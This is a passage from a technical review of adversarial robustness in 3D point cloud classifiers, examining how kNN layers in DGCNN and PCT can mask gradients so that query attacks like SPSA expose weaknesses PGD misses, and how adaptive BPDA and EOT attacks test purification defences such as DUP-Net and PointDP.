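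The training attack used seven PGD steps of size 0.01, and the test attack used 200 steps of size 0.005, both with ε = 0.05. PCT normally uses farthest point sampling. This method picks different points each time the attack moves the cloud, and it made adversarial training unstable. Sun, Cao and colleagues replaced the sampling with two layers of EdgeConv, the operation that DGCNN uses to combine a point with its neighbours. Both models therefore contained kNN layers, with k = 20 in DGCNN and k = 32 in PCT.

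| | PointNet | DGCNN | PCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, clean accuracy | 88.7% | 91.5% | 92.1% |
| Ordinary training, under PGD | 0.3% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Adversarial training, clean accuracy | 87.7% | 90.6% | 89.7% |
| Adversarial training, under PGD | 37.9% | 62.0% | 49.1% |
| Best with self-supervised pre-training, under PGD | 52.1% | 67.4% | 51.3% |

Pre-training helped PointNet most. Training on the self-supervised task and classification together worked less well than pre-training, and usually lowered PCT's robust accuracy. Results varied little between training runs. Over five random seeds, Sun, Cao and colleagues measured an average robust accuracy of 61.7% for the plain adversarially trained DGCNN and 66.9% for the best pre-trained one.

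They attributed DGCNN's lead to EdgeConv, a layer that combines each point with its neighbours. They argued that this layer learns the local shape of the surface, which limits how much a few moved points can affect the final output. PointNet has no such layer, and attention in PCT lets every point influence every other.

Sun, Cao and colleagues also ran MIM, PGD with a margin loss, and the APGD part of AutoAttack. DGCNN remained the most robust of the three models. Transfer attacks between models trained with different random seeds left accuracy about ten points higher than direct attacks, and random noise did little damage. Sun, Cao and colleagues took the transfer results as further confirmation that the robustness was real. But a transfer attack also follows gradients, here from a model with the same architecture and training. If kNN layers make the gradients misleading on one such model,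 they probably do so on the other. Transfer attacks are also weak on point clouds in general. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (2019) found that a basic gradient attack transferred poorly between PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN, although adding momentum helped. The 2021 study did not include a query attack.

### The reversal

*PointDP* (Sun, Nie and colleagues, 2022) mainly proposes a defence that repairs the input, but it also reports SPSA and NAttack results for adversarially trained versions of the same three architectures. The table shows accuracy at ε = 0.05. "AutoAttack" again means only APGD.

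| Model | Unmodified | PGD | AutoAttack | SPSA | NAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87.8% | 52.1% | 40.5% | 56.7% | 55.1% |
| DGCNN | 90.6% | 67.4% | 56.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| PCT | 89.7% | 51.3% | 47.2% | 11.4% | 6.5% |

DGCNN has the highest accuracy under the gradient attacks. Under the strongest attack on each model, however, PointNet has the highest accuracy, at 40.5%, while DGCNN and PCT fall to 5.4% and 6.5%. If the attacks used the same models, objects and budget, SPSA found adversarial inputs that PGD missed for at least 59.6% of the objects on DGCNN and 39.9% on PCT.

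On PointNet, which serves as a control, SPSA and NAttack came within five points of PGD, so they were reasonably strong, but AutoAttack still did much better than either. In the earlier PointNet comparison, SPSA with 2,000 queries trailed MIM by 45.7 points on the max-pooling model. Sun, Nie and colleagues probably used many more queries. They report running their attacks for 200 steps, but not how many samples SPSA and NAttack used per step or how wide the probes were, so the number of queries needed to expose the problem is unknown.

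The table does not make clear which models were attacked. It is labelled as standard adversarial training, but its PGD figures are identical to the best self-supervised results from 2021. Its clean accuracies for DGCNN and PCT match those of the plain adversarially trained models, which had scored 62.0% and 49.1% under PGD. The table may therefore combine figures from different models, but the query attacks would still beat the gradient attacks. With 62.0% as the PGD figure, SPSA beats PGD by 54.2 points on DGCNN. NAttack beats AutoAttack by 51.0 points, and that comparison doesn't use the PGD figures.

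### How a neighbour list can mislead the gradient

EdgeConv computes new features for point i from its own features xᵢ and those of its neighbours:

x′ᵢ = max over j in N(i) of ReLU( θ_q · (xⱼ − xᵢ) + θ_p · xᵢ )

N(i) is the list of the k points nearest to point i, and θ_q and θ_p are trained weights. To build the list, the layer computes all the distances, sorts them and keeps the array indices of the k smallest. It then uses these indices to look up features.

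The gradient passes through the looked-up features to the points they came from, but not through the indices used to look them up, because those are whole numbers. It is therefore correct for small moves that leave the same neighbours selected, but it doesn't show which points would enter or leave the list after a larger move. Sun, Nie and colleagues argue that the repeated use of such layers in DGCNN and PCT obstructs the gradient, and cite the SPSA and NAttack results as confirmation.

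Max pooling also selects values, but its output is continuous because two values are equal at the moment one overtakes the other, even though the slope changes there. A kNN layer selects neighbors by distance but returns their features. Two neighbors at the same distance can lie on opposite sides of the center point and have very different features, so the output can jump when one replaces the other.

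Such switches are common at ε = 0.05. If 1,024 points lie at random on a sphere of radius 1, a point's 20th neighbour is about 0.28 away and its 21st is typically only 0.007 further. If every coordinate moves up or down by 0.05 at random, about four of each point's 20 neighbours change. That is roughly 4,000 changes in the first layer, and DGCNN selects new neighbours again in later layers. Most switches are probably harmless, since random noise hardly lowers the accuracy of the trained models, so an attacker has to find the combinations that change the prediction.

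### One neighbour switch, step by step

Suppose three points lie on a line, with P at 0, A at −0.04 and B at 0.05. The layer uses only the nearest neighbour of P and outputs h, the neighbour's position minus P's. The attacker can shift P by any t from −0.05 to 0.05, while A and B stay fixed. A is nearest when t is below 0.005, and B is nearest when t is above it. At t = 0.005, both are 0.045 away.

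| Shift t | Nearest neighbour | Output h |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | A | 0.010 |
| 0 | A | −0.040 |
| 0.004 | A | −0.044 |
| 0.006 | B | 0.044 |
| 0.03 | B | 0.020 |
| 0.05 | B | 0.000 |

The undefended classifier errs whenever h is above 0. Apart from the jump at 0.005, h has a slope of −1 with respect to t, so a gradient attack moves P to the left to raise h. At t = −0.05, h reaches 0.01, which causes an error. The kNN layer has not protected the undefended model, because the gradient led to an error without a neighbour switch.

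If the model is trained against seven PGD steps of 0.01 from random starting points, as in the 2021 study, even a start at t = 0.05 ends at −0.02. Every training input therefore ends with A as the neighbour and an h of at most 0.01. Training can remove all the errors on these inputs by raising the threshold from 0 to 0.02. A test with 200 PGD steps then ends at t = −0.05, where h is still 0.01, so it produces no errors.

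The model is still easy to fool. Any shift between 0.005 and 0.03 makes B the neighbour and gives an h above 0.02. At t = 0, the gradient points away from these shifts.

With a probe size of 0.01, SPSA finds h = 0.04 on the right and h = −0.03 on the left, so it estimates a slope of +3.5. One step of 0.01 to the right causes a misclassification. With a probe size of 0.001, A remains the neighbour at both probes, and SPSA gives the same misleading slope of −1 as the exact gradient.

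PGD could also succeed here if the tester checked the prediction at every step instead of only at the final position. About 45% of random starts lie to the right of the switch. From there, P either starts in the failing region or passes through it on its way left. In a real cloud, an error may require many switches at once. If ten independent points each had to start to the right of their switch, about 0.03% of random starts would meet this condition.

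### Why undefended models still fall to PGD

kNN layers alone do not block gradient attacks. With ordinary training, DGCNN keeps only 3.2% accuracy under PGD, and PCT keeps 2.3%. Sun, Nie and colleagues report 0% accuracy for most undefended models under gradient attacks that shift points. *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* lists two other gradient attacks that fooled an undefended DGCNN on every object at ε = 0.18, more than three times the usual 0.05.

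The example shows how these results can be consistent. An undefended model has adversarial inputs almost everywhere, and a gradient attack can reach many of them with few or no helpful switches. Adversarial training removes those that the training attack finds. If that attack follows gradients, the adversarial inputs on the other side of a switch remain, and a test with the same kind of attack misses them too.

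Jiachen Sun, the lead author of both papers, had anticipated the problem in the 2020 study of pooling operations. In that study, Sun, Koenig and colleagues wrote that layers such as kNN would make adversarial training ineffective, and they chose simpler networks partly for this reason. Median pooling had shown a milder form of the same failure, but running the attack for more steps or adding momentum exposed much of the weakness. DGCNN still classified more than half of the objects correctly after 200 steps of PGD or APGD.

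An undefended DGCNN kept 64% accuracy under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 1.25, which suggests that kNN layers can sometimes hinder a gradient attack even without adversarial training. Sun, Nie and colleagues attribute this to DGCNN's changing neighbour lists, which drop points that have become outliers. An ℓ2 attack can use much of its budget to move a few points a long way. Once these points drop out of other points' neighbour lists, they have less influence, so the model may really be harder to fool. But the attack may also simply have failed to find more effective perturbations.

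An ℓ∞ attack can distinguish between the two explanations. If no coordinate moves by more than 0.0225, the total change stays within an ℓ2 norm of 1.25, so a tester can run the signed version of PGD with ε = 0.0225 on the same DGCNN. If accuracy falls well below 64%, the ℓ2 attack missed adversarial inputs within its budget.

### Other explanations for the reversal

The kNN explanation fits the three models, but PointNet differs from DGCNN and PCT in more than the kNN layer. If the attacks were run correctly, the SPSA and NAttack results show that the gradient attacks missed adversarial inputs, but not why they missed them.

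A tester should first rule out a fault in the query attacks. If the code still clipped values to the pixel range from 0 to 1, it would flatten most of the cloud, and accuracy would collapse without any valid adversarial input. PointNet's 56.7% is evidence against an error this crude, unless the experimenters used different code for each model. The tester should save the clouds that SPSA returns, confirm that no coordinate has changed by more than 0.05, and resubmit each cloud on its own. The model must be in evaluation mode, because otherwise batch normalisation can make a cloud's prediction depend on the other clouds in its batch.

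Sun, Nie and colleagues used a subset of 128 objects for computationally demanding attacks on their own defence, but do not say whether they also used it for SPSA and NAttack on the adversarially trained models. Even with only 128 objects, the 95% interval around 7.8% would run from about 4% to 14%, far below the 67.4% under PGD, so sampling error can't explain the gap. Running every attack on the same objects would still be better, because it would show which objects were misclassified only under the query attacks.

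Random sampling inside the model could also cause the reversal. Sun, Nie and colleagues report that farthest point sampling prevents adversarial training from working on PointNet++ and CurveNet, because training either fails to converge or fits one random seed. DGCNN doesn't use this sampling, and neither did the 2021 version of PCT. If the 2022 tests used the same designs, random sampling can't explain the reversal. Submitting the same cloud several times and comparing the scores would show whether the tested models sample randomly.

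Overfitting to the training attack is harder to rule out. On PointNet, *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (2023) found that training on a mixture of attacks worked well against point dropping and two shifting attacks but poorly against two others, KNN and L3A. A DGCNN trained only on PGD inputs might similarly have learned to recognise how PGD typically moves points.

However, the adversarially trained DGCNN also withstood gradient attacks not used in its training. Sun, Cao and colleagues report that a targeted Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss, succeeded on 98.1% of objects against the ordinarily trained DGCNN but only 7.6% against the one with plain adversarial training. Part of this drop may reflect the difficulty of targeted attacks. If the model did overfit, it would have to be to gradient attacks in general, which is close to what the kNN explanation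 predicts. PointNet had the same kind of training but showed no reversal, so the architecture must matter as well.

Training against a different attack would help to separate the two explanations. *PointCAT* (2022) trains the classifier together with a network that generates adversarial noise, instead of running a gradient attack on each input. If a DGCNN trained this way withstood SPSA, that would show that its kNN layers do not make robust training impossible. If it still failed, overfitting to PGD would not fully explain the failure.

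### Testing the neighbour switches directly

The adversarial clouds that SPSA finds allow a more direct test of the kNN explanation. For each object, the test requires the original cloud, the adversarial cloud and the neighbour lists that each layer computes for both.

1. Run the model on the adversarial cloud, but force every kNN layer to use the lists from the original cloud. If the prediction becomes correct again, the neighbour switches were necessary for the error.
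2. Run the model on the original cloud with the lists from the adversarial one. If it now errs, the switches were sufficient even without the movement of the points.
3. Repeat both runs with random shifts of the same size. Mixing lists and coordinates from two clouds is unnatural, and this control shows how much damage the mixing does by itself.

If most adversarial clouds still fool the model when it uses the original neighbour lists, neighbour switches are not the main cause of the errors. PGD then failed for some other reason, such as getting stuck at local peaks in the loss, and more starts or larger steps might help.

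A tester can also start PGD from SPSA's adversarial clouds and check whether it raises the loss further. These clouds already fool the model, so success at the first step isn't evidence that PGD works. In the three-point example, PGD would move P from t = 0.01 back across the switch, and the model would classify the cloud correctly again. If PGD instead keeps raising the loss, the gradient is useful in that region, and the difficulty lies in reaching it. The tester can then start PGD at several positions between the original cloud and SPSA's, and record how close to SPSA's cloud it must start to succeed.

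For a cleaner comparison than PointNet provides, a tester could change DGCNN slightly, computing each object's neighbour lists once from the unmodified cloud and keeping them fixed during training and attack. If the reversal disappeared in this model but remained in an otherwise identical one with ordinary kNN layers, the neighbour switches would be the likely cause. Fixed lists would not be usable as a defence, because a real classifier never sees the unmodified version of an attacked cloud.

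### Giving the gradient information about neighbours

An attacker with the weights can also try to repair the gradient by replacing the hard choice with a smooth one, but only in the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues did this for shattered gradients.

In the example, the smooth version uses both possible neighbours. B gets the weight

w_B = 1 / (1 + exp((d_B − d_A) / τ))

and A gets the rest, where d_A and d_B are the distances from P. The temperature τ sets how gradually the weight shifts from one neighbour to the other. At t = 0 with τ = 0.01, B has a weight of 0.27. Moving P to the right increases this weight, and the slope of the averaged output is about +2.5 instead of −1. A signed step of 0.01 now goes in the right direction and fools the real model.

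With τ = 0.001, B's weight is nearly zero and the slope is −0.99, so the attack fails as before. The temperature has to be large enough to include neighbours that a permitted move could bring in, much as SPSA needs a wide enough probe. If it is too large, distant points that could never enter the list affect the gradient. In a full EdgeConv layer, the smooth version would have to cover more than the current 20 neighbours, perhaps the nearest 40, so each step would take more computation.

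If PGD with this gradient reduced DGCNN's accuracy to around 8%, that would support the kNN explanation and provide an attack that needs much less compute than SPSA. The attack could also replace ordinary PGD during training, so that the model learned from inputs on both sides of a switch. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the smooth version might approximate the real layer poorly.

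### What later tests include

*A Critical Revisit of Adversarial Robustness in 3D Point Cloud Recognition* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the conference version of the PointDP paper, repeats the conclusion that adversarial training on point cloud models suffers from gradient masking. Replicating this finding would require adversarially training a new DGCNN or PCT and running a strong query attack on it. Two later studies do not meet these requirements, though they might appear to.

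In *Improving Adversarial Robustness for 3D Point Cloud Recognition at Test-Time*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran SPSA and NAttack on 512 objects, using PointNet++ and PCT classifiers. They tested models protected by PointDP, with and without further training on the incoming test data. They did not test the adversarially trained models on which query attacks beat gradient attacks. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (2023) covers adversarial training but does not include SPSA, NES or NAttack. Its black-box tests use transfer attacks built on PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN.

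High scores for adversarially trained kNN models therefore still need to be checked with query attacks. *APC* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 79.0% for an adversarially trained DGCNN over seven attacks, which do not include SPSA or NES. The 2022 result does not prove that this model is equally fragile, since the training and the attacks differ, but the average does not rule it out.

A first check needs only five objects. In the 2022 results, SPSA fooled DGCNN on at least 88% of the objects that had survived PGD, assuming both attacks used the same model and objects. If another model had the same weakness, SPSA would have about a 1 in 48,000 chance of failing on all five objects chosen at random from those that survived PGD. Even at 200,000 queries per object, the check would take only a million model evaluations.

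## Testing defences that filter, repair or randomise the input

In DGCNN and PCT, the layers suspected of producing misleading gradients are part of the classifier. Many defences instead put a step that may have the same effect in front of the classifier. They delete outlying points, rebuild the surface, or add noise and then remove it, and pass the cleaned cloud to an ordinary classifier. If g is the cleaning step and f the classifier, the defended model computes f(g(X)) for an input cloud X.

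An attacker who computes gradients on the classifier f alone is running a transfer attack, because the adversarial input must then survive a cleaning step g that the attack ignored. Computing gradients through g often fails too, because deletion, random noise and long repair loops are typical causes of gradient masking. A fair test needs an adaptive attack, which is redesigned for the defence being tested.

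### Two standard repairs

For steps without a useful derivative, Athalye and colleagues use the method suggested earlier for kNN layers, which replaces a step with a smooth approximation only in the backward pass. They call it Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If g changes its input very little, the identity function is a good enough approximation, and the rule becomes

∇f(g(X)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the cleaned cloud g(X)

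The attacker cleans the cloud, computes the classifier's gradient there, and applies that gradient to the uncleaned cloud. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack usually needs more steps. The forward pass has to use the real cleaning step. When Athalye and colleagues used an approximation of the defence in both passes, the attack was either ineffective or many times weaker.

On a point cloud, the identity approximation only makes sense if each output point corresponds to an input point. A filter that deletes points meets this condition for the points it keeps. If a defence samples new points from a rebuilt surface, that correspondence is lost and the attacker needs another approximation, such as passing each output point's gradient to the nearest input point.

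The repair for randomness is Expectation over Transformation (EOT). If the defence applies a random transformation t, the attack maximises the average loss over many draws of t, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ average of L(f(t(X)), y) = average of ∇L(f(t(X)), y)

Simple random sampling is a defence that drops 500 points at random. In a cloud of 1,024 points, 49% therefore receive no gradient in any one run. Over ten runs, the chance that a given point is dropped every time is below 0.1%. Athalye and colleagues also used ten runs per step to break an image defence that randomly switches off units in the network.

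When part of a defence is both random and non-differentiable, an attacker can combine BPDA with repeated runs of the defence. *PurSAMERE* (2026) describes this attack as s steps of BPDA with k independent runs of the defence in each. With 200 steps and 20 runs per step, the defence runs 4,000 times for each attacked input.

### DUP-Net: putting the filter into the attack

DUP-Net (2019) first removes outliers. For each point, it computes the average distance to the two nearest neighbours and deletes the point if that average is at least 1.1 standard deviations above the mean for the whole cloud. A second network, PU-Net, then adds points to bring the cloud up to 2,048 before PointNet classifies it.

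PU-Net is differentiable, so only the filter blocks a gradient attack. Sun, Koenig and colleagues treat the filter as a mask. At each step, they run it and pass the gradient only to the points it keeps. The table shows their results on ModelNet40. The first three attacks are targeted Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attacks, which look for the smallest change in ℓ2 norm that produces a chosen wrong category.

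| Attack | PointNet alone | With PU-Net | Full DUP-Net | Mean ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 87.5% | 86.3% | 0 |
| C&W on PointNet alone | 0.0% | 23.9% | 84.5% | 0.77 |
| C&W on PointNet and PU-Net | 2.3% | 0.0% | 74.7% | 0.71 |
| C&W on the full DUP-Net | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.62 |
| PGD, ε = 0.05 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.8% | – |

The original evaluation of DUP-Net used the first of these attacks, which left 84.5% accuracy. An attack that included PU-Net but not the filter left 74.7%, and including the filter reduced accuracy to 0.0%. An attack that accounts for most of a defence can therefore still miss most of its weakness.

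The fall from 84.5% to 0.0% does not compare two attacks at the same budget, because the successful one moved the points about twice as far. C&W stops close to the decision boundary of the model it attacks, so even a small repair can push its inputs back across. The filter does make the attacker's task harder, but PGD shows how little this helps at a fixed budget. It left 0.8% at ε = 0.05 and only 5.4% at ε = 0.01. (Sun, Koenig and colleagues call this PGD attack naive in their text and adaptive in a picture caption, so it is unclear whether it took the filter into account.)

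A rough calculation suggests why PGD gets past the filter. If 1,024 points lie at random on a sphere of radius 1, a typical point's average distance to its two nearest neighbours is about 0.07, and the filter deletes points whose average distance exceeds about 0.10. Pushing one typical point straight out by 0.05 raises its average to only about 0.085, so the filter keeps it. When every point moves, the mean and standard deviation of these distances also rise, which raises the threshold.

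DUP-Net remains a common baseline. *APC* reports 76.9% accuracy on ScanObjectNN for a PointNet protected by DUP-Net under PGD. The dataset and budget differ from those above, but the attack settings it lists also include nothing that accounts for a defence.

### GvG-PointNet++: changing the loss

GvG-PointNet++ (2020) builds the filter into the classifier. It uses each local feature to predict the centre of the whole object. If the prediction is more than 0.08 from the true centre, the model treats that region as tampered with and discards the feature.

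The original evaluation attacked this model with the cross-entropy alone. That loss contains nothing about the centre predictions, so the attack can't tell that it is causing the model to discard the very features it has changed. Sun, Koenig and colleagues added the missing term:

L_adv = L_cross-entropy − β · L_gather

L_gather measures the error in the predicted centres, and β sets its weight. The first attack raises L_adv to fool the classifier while keeping the centre predictions accurate, so that the model keeps using the altered features. A second attack maximises L_gather alone, so that the model discards too many features to classify the object.

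| Loss | ℓ∞, ε = 0.01 | ℓ∞, ε = 0.05 | ℓ2, δ = 0.08 | ℓ2, δ = 0.16 | ℓ2, δ = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 30.6% | 5.4% | 25.2% | 16.9% | 15.4% |
| L_adv | 20.1% | 2.2% | 7.5% | 4.4% | 2.1% |
| L_gather | 17.9% | 0.0% | 8.5% | 4.1% | 2.7% |

At the smallest ℓ2 budget, the new loss lowered accuracy from 25.2% to 7.5%. With the cross-entropy loss, doubling the ℓ2 budget from 0.16 to 0.32 lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points, although 15.4% of the objects were still classified correctly. Athalye and colleagues list such a small gain from a much larger budget among the signs of obfuscated gradients.

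Changing the loss would also help a query attack, since SPSA given only the cross-entropy knows nothing about the centre predictions either.

### Rebuilding or smoothing the surface

For each input, IF-Defense removes outliers and then repeatedly adjusts the coordinates of the remaining points to fit a surface inferred by a neural network. Sun, Nie and colleagues tested it with PGD at ε = 0.05, computing the gradients on the classifier alone. With the better of the defence's two published surface networks, accuracy ranged from 51.9% on CurveNet to 74.0% on PointNet++. The researchers acknowledge that this is not a strict adaptive attack and expect one designed for IF-Defense to lower accuracy further, so these figures are loose upper limits.

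The clean accuracies in that test also look wrong. With the other surface network, all six classifiers have the same accuracy as they do without any defence, to a tenth of a percentage point. A defence that rebuilds every object is unlikely to leave all six results unchanged, so the row probably gives results for the undefended classifiers. Lin and colleagues measured between 78% and 82% on unmodified ModelNet40 objects with IF-Defense, about ten points below the undefended figures.

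*PWAVEP*, a newer purifier, links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and separates the coordinates into smooth and rapidly varying components over the resulting graph. It deletes the most suspicious points and damps the rapid variation around moderately suspicious ones. The paper reports that accuracy on adversarial inputs rises from near 0% to up to 97%. Its threat model assumes the attacker has access to the classifier and the dataset, but does not mention the purifier.

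An adaptive attack on PWAVEP looks feasible. If the attacker holds the neighbour network and the choice of suspicious points fixed during the backward pass, the damping is linear in the coordinates, so it has an exact gradient. The defence also relies on the assumption that attackers prefer rapidly varying perturbations because they are harder to notice. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget has no such preference and could use only smooth perturbations, which the purifier is designed to preserve.

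### PointDP: adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic data by removing the noise in many small steps. PointDP uses one to clean point clouds. It first mixes the suspect cloud Xₐ with Gaussian noise z:

X(t*) = √α · Xₐ + √(1 − α) · z

The factor α falls as the number of noising steps t* grows. PointDP uses t* = 10 out of a possible 200, which should be enough to mask a small perturbation while keeping the overall shape. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier receives the result. Purification lowers the clean accuracy of the six tested classifiers by an average of 4.9 percentage points.

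An encoder also summarises the suspect cloud in a list of numbers, the latent code, which guides every denoising step because noise alone would not determine which object to restore. The encoder processes Xₐ before noise is added, so an attacker can try to corrupt the code directly. Sun, Nie and colleagues include an attack that moves the code as far as possible from that of the unmodified object.

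Their main adaptive attack, BPDA-PGD, estimates the gradient through the whole denoising process with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards through the process and so avoids storing every intermediate step. Despite its name, the attack does not use the identity approximation.

The table shows accuracy at ε = 0.05. The second column comes from attacks that ignored the purifier, and the others come from the test of stronger attacks. In that test, AdvPC, an attack designed to transfer between models, presumably targets the latent code.

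| Classifier | Unmodified | PGD, purifier ignored | BPDA-PGD | EOT-AutoAttack | AdvPC | SPSA | NAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 86.8% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 76.6% | 75.2% |
| PointNet++ | 87.9% | 80.6% | 78.6% | 79.9% | 76.8% | 78.9% | 77.9% |
| DGCNN | 86.9% | 80.3% | 79.2% | 79.1% | 79.4% | 74.9% | 74.4% |
| PCT | 87.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% | 76.5% | 79.8% | 78.5% | 78.0% |
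| CurveNet | 88.0% | 74.8% | 73.9% | 75.9% | 72.9% | 76.4% | 76.1% |
| PointMLP | 88.2% | 79.8% | 77.7% | 78.9% | 75.4% | 80.9% | 78.9% |

At this budget, the results reported by Sun, Nie and colleagues don't support their statements that BPDA-PGD is the strongest adaptive attack and that black-box attacks are "much less effective". NAttack, a black-box attack, lowers accuracy further than BPDA-PGD on three of the six classifiers and less on the other three. Average accuracy is 76.8% under NAttack and 77.1% under BPDA-PGD. On DGCNN, SPSA and NAttack both leave accuracy more than four points lower than BPDA-PGD does. AdvPC gives the lowest accuracy on four classifiers, and BPDA-PGD on only one. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.25, BPDA-PGD does have a small lead, with an average accuracy of 73.8% against 75.5% for NAttack.

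Most of these differences are too small to interpret. With only 128 clouds in the adaptive and query tests, the standard error of an accuracy near 77% is 3.7 points. The gap between BPDA-PGD and NAttack on DGCNN amounts to about six clouds. (An accuracy of 79.2% isn't a whole number of clouds out of 128, so some figures may be averages over several runs.)

Following the gradient through the purifier lowered accuracy by only 0.9 to 2.1 points compared with ignoring the purifier (second column). On DUP-Net, the same change to the C&W attack lowered accuracy by 84.5 points. Either purification removes nearly all the adversarial inputs within the budget, or the gradient through the purifier barely helped the attacker.

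### Whether obfuscation can be a defence

Sun, Nie and colleagues acknowledge that PointDP depends on gradient obfuscation. They argue that this can still make a good defence "as long as the obfuscation is sophisticated enough", because PointDP's many random steps are hard to model with BPDA and EOT. They therefore conclude that their evaluation shows PointDP's actual robustness.

The paper's conclusion doesn't follow from its argument. If BPDA and EOT can't model the purifier, tests that use them can't measure how robust it is. The same holds for the query attacks, which the paper says the randomness also hinders. The paper does concede that a future attack might break the defence.

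Experience with DiffPure, the image defence that PointDP adapts, makes this more than a theoretical worry. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) traces how its measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as the attacks improved:

| Attack on DiffPure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack with estimated gradients, from the original paper | 70.64% |
| PGD with full gradients and EOT | 46.84% |
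| White-box attack with the randomness under control | 16.8% |

The attack in the first row used the adjoint method, which PointDP's BPDA-PGD also uses. *ADBM* (2024) reports that later work identified the adjoint method as a flawed attack, and that some of the improved attacks still used too few steps or too few EOT samples.

The identity approximation is no substitute for exact gradients when testing a diffusion purifier. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) explains that testers often choose it because exact gradients through a diffusion model take so much time and memory. But *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that the approximation works far better on simple image filters, which barely change a clean input, than on diffusion purifiers, which change it substantially.

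Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested what the randomness contributes in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They attacked DiffPure with APGD and found 67% accuracy with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when the defence alternated between two, and 88% with three, the same as with fresh noise for each run. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising. An attacker can average exactly over three patterns, so the 21-point gain from one pattern to three probably has little to do with unpredictability and more to do with how easily changing noise disrupts this particular attack.

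Randomness can still give some protection. The 16.8% figure for DiffPure applies to an attacker who knows the noise in advance. An attacker who faces fresh noise has to find a perturbation that works for most draws, and 46.84% is the more relevant estimate for that case.

A randomised defence protects less if the attacker can submit the same input repeatedly. If the model classifies an input correctly with probability p each time, it gets all N attempts right with probability p^N. Suppose robust accuracy is 75% in a single attempt because every object has a 75% chance of being classified correctly. Only 5.6% of objects then survive ten attempts. But if the model is always right on three quarters of the objects and always wrong on the rest, accuracy stays at 75%. Single-attempt accuracy is the same in both cases, so a test of a randomised defence should record how often each object fails over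 many runs.

### Query attacks on a randomised model

Noise from a purifier can easily be much larger than the difference in loss between SPSA's two probes. Suppose that the loss on one cloud varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that a full signed step along the exact gradient would raise the average loss by 5. If all gradient entries are equal in size, the true slope along a random SPSA direction is typically 1.8. With a probe size of 0.01, the noise adds an error of about 35 to the estimate of that slope. The attacker then needs nearly 400 times as many directions to reach the same accuracy as on a model without randomness, so 2,000 queries give about as much accuracy as five would on that model.

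A probe size of 0.05 cuts the factor to about 16 but badly roughens the cloud. Wider sampling may be why NAttack beat SPSA in all 12 of PointDP's comparisons (six classifiers at both budgets), though never by more than two points. Again, giving both probes the same random seed avoids most of the problem.

Randomness also causes false successes. If the model has a 1% chance of misclassifying an unmodified object on each query, it will almost certainly do so at least once in 2,000 queries, and an attack that stops at that error has not found an adversarial example. To guard against this, Athalye and colleagues also report results that count an attack as successful only if the model misclassifies the image ten times out of ten. Another option is to finish the attack and then score the result on fresh noise.

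Attackers can also repeat queries during the search. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), a simulated attacker submitted each probe several times and discarded those that received inconsistent answers. This raised the attacker's effective attack rate by 16.7% against a defender that randomised its responses.

### The retest of PointDP and a classifier that keeps learning

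Lin and colleagues retested PointDP while developing Purified Self-Training, a defence that keeps training the classifier during use. It purifies each incoming cloud, then updates the classifier's weights using its most confident predictions as if they were correct labels. The table shows accuracy on ModelNet40 at ε = 0.05.

| Defence and classifier | BPDA-PGD | EOT-AutoAttack | PGD on latent code | AdvPC on latent code |
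|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointDP, PointNet++ | 64.5% | 66.1% | 45.7% | 38.9% |
| PointDP, PCT | 69.1% | 70.5% | 68.0% | 50.3% |
| PointDP, CurveNet | 65.0% | 67.7% | 65.4% | 49.7% |
| With self-training, PointNet++ | 80.4% | 78.8% | 78.7% | 64.2% |
| With self-training, PCT | 76.0% | 76.6% | 81.9% | 59.8% |
| With self-training, CurveNet | 78.1% | 76.9% | 85.1% | 63.6% |

AdvPC reduced PointNet++ to 38.9% accuracy, compared with 76.8% in the original evaluation. Part of the difference comes from the setup, because Lin and colleagues did not retrain the classifiers on purified clouds. PointNet++ scored only 78.0% even on unmodified objects, about ten points lower than originally. The remaining gap of roughly 28 points is far too large for sampling error. It fits the weakness in PointDP's design, since the encoder processes the perturbation before any noise covers it. On the hardest variant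 of ScanObjectNN, the same attack reduced PointNet++ to 16.5%, though clean accuracy there was only 47.4%.

Lin and colleagues assume that the attacker has the classifier's original weights but not those updated by self-training, so the attacks target an older version of the model. Some of the gain from self-training may come from the attacker's outdated weights.

Lin and colleagues ran two query attacks, SPSA and NAttack, on PointNet++ and PCT to check whether the benefit of self-training comes from hiding the changing model. Their chart shows higher accuracy with self-training than with PointDP alone, for both classifiers and both attacks, and they conclude that it does not. This conclusion holds only if the query attacks ran against the model as it changed. In their main protocol, the adversarial inputs come from attacks on the frozen original. If the query attacks also targeted the frozen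 original, they had the same outdated information as the gradient attacks and couldn't settle the question.

### Exact gradients through a purifier

A stronger test of PointDP could use methods from recent work on images. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) attacks purifiers that protect AI agents reading web pages. It computes exact gradients through every denoising step and averages the loss over noise draws. To save memory, it uses activation checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the others.

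The same paper checks whether its attack ran long enough. Continuing to 180 steps, with one restart of APGD, lowered accuracy by another 2.5 percentage points on one purifier and 15.0 on another, so even a carefully designed attack can stop too early. Rescoring the attacked inputs with 32 fresh noise draws changed the main results by at most 2.6 percentage points, which rules out lucky draws as a major cause of the attack's success.

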